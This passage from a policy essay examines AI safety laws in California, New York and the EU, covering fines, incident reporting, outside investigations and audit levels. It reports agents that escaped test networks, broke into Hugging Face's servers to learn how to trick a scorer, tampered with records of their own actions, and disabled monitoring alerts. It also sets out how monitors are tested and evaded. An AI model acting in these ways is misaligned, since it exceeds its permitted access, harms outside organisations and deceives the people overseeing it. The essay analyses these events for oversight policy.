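A more careful rival that promised three rounds of outside testing but finished only two before a rushed release would have broken its framework and could be fined, even though its model had been tested far more thoroughly. Companies therefore have a reason to make few promises or vague ones. OpenAI's separate governance framework for legal purposes fits this incentive, though the company may simply have wanted a document organised around the law's requirements.

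Defenders of publication reply that a weak plan will embarrass the company that wrote it. Researchers can compare a dozen frameworks, as METR did, and show that one company tests less than the others. Customers, insurers and employees can then ask why. Companies already faced some of this pressure when publication was voluntary, but the worst companies could avoid it by publishing nothing, as several signatories of the Seoul commitments did. Some of those signatories may be too small for SB 53 to cover.

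Evidence from restaurant hygiene grading suggests caution about how much disclosure achieves. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a grade card of A, B or C in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the data, found no such effect, and attributed the apparent improvement to the decline of an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region. Restaurant grades are also far easier to read and compare than safety frameworks, because inspectors give each restaurant a single letter on a common scale.

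In negligence cases, courts treat what other companies do as evidence of how much care is reasonable. If five developers publish plans that include outside testing for biological weapons, the sixth will struggle to argue that such testing is impractical. But a company can be negligent even if it follows common practice, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs at the time didn't carry them.

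However, someone can bring such a lawsuit only after being harmed, and a catastrophe may leave nobody able to pay for the damage. By then, the plan's weakness will already have been public. New York's office could reduce the problem by making rules that require more information, and the AI Office can challenge the tests. California's attorney general can do neither under SB 53.

### How large the fines can be

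For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation works out at:

$1,000,000 ÷ $50,000,000,000 = 0.00002, or 0.002%

The company would earn that much in about ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Amount for a firm with $50 billion in revenue | Share of revenue |
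|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | $3 million | 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 3% |

California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to reach the EU figure. SB 53 doesn't define how to count them, so a court might treat a month of missed tests as one violation or as thirty.

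Both states originally considered larger fines. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed up to $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A $30 million fine is 0.06% of $50 billion in annual revenue but 6% of $500 million, so a fixed amount has much less effect on the largest developers than on a company just above the $500 million threshold. Smaller frontier developers face no fine under SB 53, because its penalty clause names only large ones.

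California's older consumer law can cost a company far more. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

### Enforcement and doubts about compliance

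By early December 2026, California had not announced any penalty under SB 53. The first prominent accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had reached OpenAI's "high" threshold for cybersecurity. The group believed that the company's framework required extra safeguards against misalignment at that level, which OpenAI did not appear to have in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It argued that the safeguards were required only for models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work independently for long periods.

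If a court accepted that explanation, the company's own unclear drafting would have protected it. OpenAI could also cite SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, but that exemption covers only false statements, not a failure to follow the framework.

After the Hugging Face breach, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his department was also monitoring whether the wider industry complied with state law.

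On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, and then missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The older laws have practical advantages for Bonta. He does not have to show that OpenAI's statements concerned a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and he can ask the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. Under SB 53, he could seek only a fine. The case therefore tests whether general law can hold a developer to its public statements, and may reveal little about SB 53.

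Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, had already said at a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She did not accuse any particular company, and she had just remarked that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, so part of her doubt may have been about whether the law applied to anyone. Mission Local understood her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident.

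Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the state had opened a secure portal for developers' reports and could receive their quarterly summaries of internal risks. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had arrived, he gave no number but said that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the OpenAI breach had not met the reporting threshold.

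Outsiders can see whether a company has posted a framework and whether its model reports appeared on time, but not whether staff ran the promised tests properly or whether the confidential summaries reached the state. Eleven days after the hearing, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, called for the law to go further. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

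From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed. It will not name companies or employees, but it could be the first official indication of whether people inside these companies believe their employers are following their safety plans.

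## Incident reporting and investigation

An incident report describes what went wrong, which is often more useful to the government and other developers than a published safety plan describing what a company intends to do. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a statement from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent cases in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

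A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a test environment with an unnoticed route to the internet. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. An incident, in the narrow sense, is an event that caused harm, though many laws and companies also use the word for near misses. OpenAI had all three in 2026. The hazard was a test network with a route to the internet. The near miss occurred when an unreleased model escaped and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, as KQED reports; no resulting damage has come to light. The incident followed when other models broke into Hugging Face.

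### Four choices in a reporting rule

Anyone writing a reporting rule has to decide what counts as an incident, how fast the report must arrive, who receives it, and whether to make it public.

Some reporting rules cover only events that cause serious harm. This keeps the number of reports small, but the government learns of a danger only after someone is hurt. Other rules list specific events that must be reported. US airlines, for example, must immediately notify federal accident investigators of a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if the aircraft lands safely and nobody is hurt. The airline doesn't have to estimate how dangerous the event was, so it has little room to dispute whether a report is required.

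Faster reports are less accurate because people who have just discovered a problem rarely understand it. Many rules therefore require a short early notice and a fuller report later. When a deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. A 24-hour deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident may produce a later report than a five-day deadline that starts when the incident occurs.

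Incident reports should go to someone who can act on them. A state office can warn other agencies, but it can't change Hugging Face's passwords. None of the laws discussed here clearly requires a developer to tell an organisation that its model broke into the organisation's systems. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into found out only because Anthropic chose to tell them.

Publishing incident reports helps customers, researchers and rival developers learn from failures. It also gives companies a reason to write as little as possible, and may help attackers if the flaw hasn't been fixed. A common compromise is for the company to report the incident confidentially at once and publish an account after fixing the flaw.

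### How SB 53 applies to the Hugging Face breach

California's SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
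4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

A frontier developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute's reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend the report as it learns more.

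Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about three of the categories. The models attacked another company's servers, and nobody is known to have been hurt as a result of stolen or altered weights. OpenAI did lose control of its models in any ordinary sense, but this caused no death or injury.

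The breach fell far short of California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. For this category, the risk must also have actually led to harm. The breach did involve conduct that can create such a risk. The legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a public collection of AI laws, lists kinds of conduct that include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI's models did both.

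These thresholds produce some odd results. If a criminal gang stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the first category would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. By then, the gang could have copied the weights any number of times.

The fourth category, which covers deception, is a much closer call. SB 53 excludes evaluations only from this category, and only those designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. Two news reports describe the exclusion more broadly. KQED wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the reporting duty as covering events outside an evaluation.

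The agents tried to deceive part of OpenAI's system. Outside investigators found that they had tampered with records of their own actions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, which is not quite the same as subverting the company's monitoring. It could also argue that the episode did not demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The law does not say how to measure such an increase.

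The second reply is stronger, but open to challenge. About 700 agents took part in an attack that nobody had ordered, and the company running them did not recognise it for more than a week. A reasonable official could treat that as evidence that a more capable model might do something far worse. Snow spoke on 10 August, 16 days before the investigators published their findings. The office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which is true but doesn't address deception.

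A later discovery at OpenAI may fit the fourth category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Ordinary internal use is not an evaluation, so the exclusion would not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a materially increased risk.

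The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised, combined summary of the reports each year. If the office keeps its current interpretation, the first summary could leave out every known breach from 2026.

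Members of the public can use the same reporting portal as developers, so Hugging Face could have reported the breach itself. However, the office is required to review only developers' reports; it "may" review the others.

KQED contrasts this secrecy with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose the loss of personal data. That law's duties fall on the organisation that held the data, so Hugging Face might have had to notify people, but OpenAI, whose models took the data, would not have.

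### The same event in New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so it did not apply to the breach. The amended act closely follows SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and the breach would raise the same argument about deception. Developers must report much sooner than under SB 53, within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

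The version that New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of the developer's controls, when the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The Hugging Face breach would have fitted that definition. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar test, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the breach. Legislators in both states had thus written rules that could catch near misses, but the laws eventually enacted mostly require reports only after harm has occurred.

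The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

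- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Models that run code on dozens of another company's servers and take its credentials have surely caused a serious cybersecurity breach. The dispute is over whether the reporting duty applied during testing. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, although Hennis questioned whether it had to. Under the Code, the company must send these reports to officials but does not have to publish them.

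OpenAI found evidence of its own role on 20 July. Had each rule applied, and had the breach met its conditions, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Time allowed | Last day to report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 21 July |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 4 August |

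OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, early enough to meet any of these deadlines. But its models had first run code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, nine days before the reporting period would have started. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. A shorter deadline would have made no difference in those nine days, but better monitoring would have.

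### OpenAI's proposed amendment

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI made its own proposal 18 days later, becoming the first major developer to ask for changes to California's SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around the company's internal controls.

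The amendment would cover the period in which the 2026 breaches happened, and the word "could" appears to include failed attempts. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who mocked some of OpenAI's framing, welcomed this part because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

The wording also requires a threat to confidential information, so a model that broke into a hospital's network and shut down its machines without reading any files might fall outside it. The model that posted to GitHub probably would too, unless it got past someone else's security. The quoted passage covers monitoring for serious incidents but doesn't clearly require developers to report them. To close the gap in SB 53, legislators would also have to add such conduct to the definition of a critical safety incident.

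As of early December, California had not done so. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. The company supported four California bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, but none concerned incident reporting. Two were about safety assessments and auditors, one was about companion chatbots for children, and one was about biological threats.

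In November a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended that California widen incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story, notes that legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent.

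The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, because under a 48-hour rule with today's definition, the state would still say that OpenAI had nothing to report.

### The terms of the outside investigation

Officials can learn from a report that an incident happened, but to find out why, investigators need access to the people, records and models involved. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to demand any of these. After the Hugging Face breach, the company that caused it decided how much outsiders could examine.

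OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page report and the two organisations published their own 91-page analysis.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, did the outside investigation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment (METR, 2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including the agents' unedited written reasoning, and OpenAI arranged conversations with its staff. Redwood's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, with a focus on the final week, and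 states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The team's scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, how OpenAI investigated the breach, and how it planned to prevent another one. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Even on these terms, the investigation corrected the public account of why the models broke into Hugging Face. Most reports, including early ones from OpenAI, said that the models were looking for the answers to their test. METR and Redwood told Fortune that the agents could already produce answers by then, and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the reason for the break-in. METR called the access "an excellent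 precedent" for independent investigation.

Critics accepted the quality of the work but objected to its limits. Calvin told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when, and that the report hardly dealt with the company's organisational failures. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a law requiring companies to let investigators in once an incident reached a set severity.

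This criticism is fair. Staff had seen a model reach the internet in May, seven weeks before the breach, and OpenAI concedes in its own report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A regulator would most want to know why they did not, but the outside team was not allowed to ask. OpenAI may have had an ordinary legal reason for this, since findings about its negligence would help anyone suing it, but that is a reason to expect similar limits on future investigations.

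METR had asked for much more in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

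Investigators would first try to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or cooperated with each other, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause. They might trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would correct it.

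METR wants investigators of an AI incident to be able to run the models involved themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model with some of the data removed to see whether the behaviour disappears. Retraining a frontier model could be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably have to use smaller models or repeat only part of the training. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts.

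### Near misses and accident boards in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

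The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. NASA removes identifying details, looks for patterns, and sends out warnings. The FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but this policy doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports.

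The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been fully independent of the transport department since 1975, investigates US aviation accidents. It can demand documents and testimony, and it usually publishes the basic facts within about a month and its full findings a year or two later. The manufacturer and the airline take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board leads the investigation and decides the probable cause alone. It can make recommendations but can't fine anyone or change the rules. Because it is separate from the FAA, it can also criticise the regulator.

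Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though claimants can still use much of the underlying factual evidence. A similar rule for AI would weaken one of the likely reasons for OpenAI's restrictions, because a company could let investigators judge its conduct without the risk that claimants would use their conclusions against it in court.

A closer precedent comes from computer security, where the US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, partly modelled on the NTSB. The board examined how hackers linked to China had read senior American officials' email through Microsoft's systems, and concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate public explanation uncorrected for months. These are the kinds of findings that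 OpenAI's terms ruled out. However, the board could not compel evidence, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. A board that is meant to last also needs its own statute, since the new administration was able to dismiss this one's members in January 2025 while they were investigating another major series of hacks.

Confidential near-miss reports would be harder to arrange in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so NASA can remove the name from a report and keep the details that make it useful. There are only a few frontier developers, so anyone in the field might recognise which one a report described. AI incidents also reflect company decisions more often than one person's mistake, so excusing the person who reports doesn't settle how to treat the company. Still, the TWA crash is a good reason to try. OpenAI's staff saw a model reach the internet in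 May. If they had warned other developers, Anthropic might have searched its test records two months earlier.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

Companies may send so many reports that officials miss the important ones. American banks file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year, partly because a bank can be punished for failing to file one but rarely for filing too many. A vague duty to report any event that "increases risk" could similarly lead AI companies to report too much, since a single test may involve thousands of runs.

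Judging by the numbers so far, a well-drafted rule would probably not overwhelm regulators with reports. Even after Anthropic widened its search, it knew of only four severe breaches. If the law covered each episode in which a model gained unauthorised access to someone else's system, a developer might file a few reports a year. One official could read reports on all 44 incidents in METR's broader set in a week. The rule should count the Hugging Face attack as one incident, not 700.

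Security is a more serious objection. A detailed report on how a model escaped would help anyone trying to repeat it, and governments sometimes lose secrets. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system that held security plans for chemical plants and was run by the US government's cybersecurity agency. An early report therefore shouldn't contain working instructions. SB 53's short form avoids this problem, and the technical details can follow through a more secure route or stay on the company's premises for investigators to read. Hugging Face published a detailed account, including code, on 29 July, less than two weeks after announcing the breach. Security may justify secrecy until a flaw is fixed, but it is a poor reason to keep the basic facts from the public permanently.

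The hardest objection to answer is that a reporting requirement may lead companies to look less carefully for incidents, as an outcome rule may. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company can avoid triggering it by not searching its records.

Heavy penalties for the incident itself would give firms more reason to hide it. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 and kept the breach quiet for a year, although laws in California and elsewhere required disclosure. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

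Legislators can change these incentives by punishing concealment much more severely than an honestly reported accident, as the FAA does with pilots. They also need to require developers to look for incidents. OpenAI's proposed monitoring requirement would help with this, although its wording is narrow, and it would work better if developers also had to keep complete test records. Investigators could then check what a company should have discovered, and a developer could no longer excuse missing an incident by saying it had not read its own logs.

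## Independent audits

Complete test records are of little use if nobody outside the company reads them. Auditors would read them routinely and check the company's claims about its safeguards before anything has visibly gone wrong, whereas investigators read them after an incident.

### How an audit differs from other outside checks

An audit needs an independent party, non-public information and a stated standard, but people often use the word for narrower exercises. An evaluator who tests one model for hacking ability learns only about that version. A red team, which attacks a system to find weaknesses, can prove that a safeguard fails but not that it works, because a better attacker might have succeeded. Someone who reviews a published report can point out bad reasoning but has to accept the company's facts.

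At a bank, the equivalent of these exercises would be testing one cash machine, hiring someone to break into the vault, and reading the annual report. An auditor might do all three, but would also go through the bank's own records to find out whether the business is in the state its managers claim.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve a public chatbot while staff use a more dangerous internal model. The company might loosen a filter after the auditor tests it. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still carry out a harmful plan when software breaks the plan into innocent-looking steps. Thieves might copy the model's weights from a research server even if the product itself has strong security.

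An audit of the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would not have covered the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face during the 2026 breaches. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about testing the final version of a model shortly before release. Those tests came much too late to catch the Hugging Face incident. Apollo stands to benefit from this argument because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but the dates support it.

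Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not cover the social harms. For each risk, auditors would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties well, but their employers would gain work if audits became common.

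### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much the auditor saw and what they had to take on trust. They also give their own rough cost estimates.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
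|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals, full safety cases, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, staff from several departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
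| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and records of computing use, and any decision or relevant employee | The monitoring equipment works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, and sites visited at short notice | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

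Level 1 was the best anyone had achieved when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its contributors thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily in the technology. Level 4 is partly meant for agreements between rival countries, such as the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

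Cost is a weak objection to the lower audit levels, at least for the largest developers. A level 2 audit might cost about as much as SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation.

### One claim at each level

A developer might claim that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour by models inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the related argument that the company would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment, partly by monitoring its models' behaviour in internal use.

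At level 1, an auditor reads a description of the monitor, interviews the people who run it, and tests it on a few dozen examples of misbehaviour. She might notice an obvious gap, such as a type of coding agent that the monitor doesn't cover. If she finds none, she can report that the design looks sensible and that the monitor caught her examples. She has only the company's word that the monitor runs on every session.

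At level 2, the auditor spends months at the company and gathers her own evidence. She could plant 100 password-theft attempts in ordinary work without warning the staff who handle alerts. If the monitor flags all 100, she can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 3% of attempts like hers. She can also check the alert logs to see whether staff respond as quickly as the company promised.

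METR has already tried part of this. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where it worked with an employee of Redwood Research and also found new weaknesses. These exercises show that both companies' monitors had weaknesses, but not how often the monitors would miss ordinary misbehaviour.

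Level 2 should also reveal safeguards that are not running as the company believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a gap in an automated filter for eleven months. The company then raised its estimate of the risk that people would misuse its models for known chemical or biological weapons.

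At Level 3, the auditor would have records of all the company's computing, in case some models run where the monitor can't see them. If the company's chips performed 10^26 operations in a month and the monitored work accounted for only 9 × 10^25, she would ask what the other 10% was used for. She would also see alerts as they came in, so staff could not alter the records before her next visit.

At level 4, the auditor assumes the company may be lying. She uses special hardware and tamper-evident logs to confirm which programs ran, separate teams repeat each other's checks, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computers. A company that secretly switched off the monitor on one cluster of machines would probably get caught.

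Even then, part of the claim would remain uncertain. The levels mostly measure how well an auditor can rule out mistakes and lies by the company, and an honest company may still be wrong about what its monitor can catch. The next model may also be better at evading the monitor than anything the auditor could test. This is a practical concern because OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use could suppress monitoring alerts.

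### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence of how audits of frontier developers go in practice. Its reviews have sometimes been unwelcome. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR also published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

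In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

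Why they agree matters as much as the agreement. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, that reason no longer applies when the company trains a more capable one. Good safeguards might keep working for a while after that.

METR based this review entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report and described the work as relatively lightweight, so it was closer to a document review than a full audit. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR changed only minor wording and some details of method in response to Anthropic's comments.

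METR had much better access for its next assessment, which asked how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

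METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. The company's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a higher true figure as plausible. From one indicator in the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97.

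In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

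METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its estimate, so the public could not see it. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

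Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because a rival would want evidence of how a company speeds up AI research. But the company could give the same explanation for hiding something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. Redactions do not always have to be this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where METR notes the removal in the report.

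### Who decides what to publish

Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions that the team of six publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

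A company that gives up its veto over publication makes a real concession, because a veto would let it bury bad audits and publish good ones. The power to redact is harder to give up. A company with no control over what is published would probably show its auditors less, and auditors may also fail to protect its secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either.

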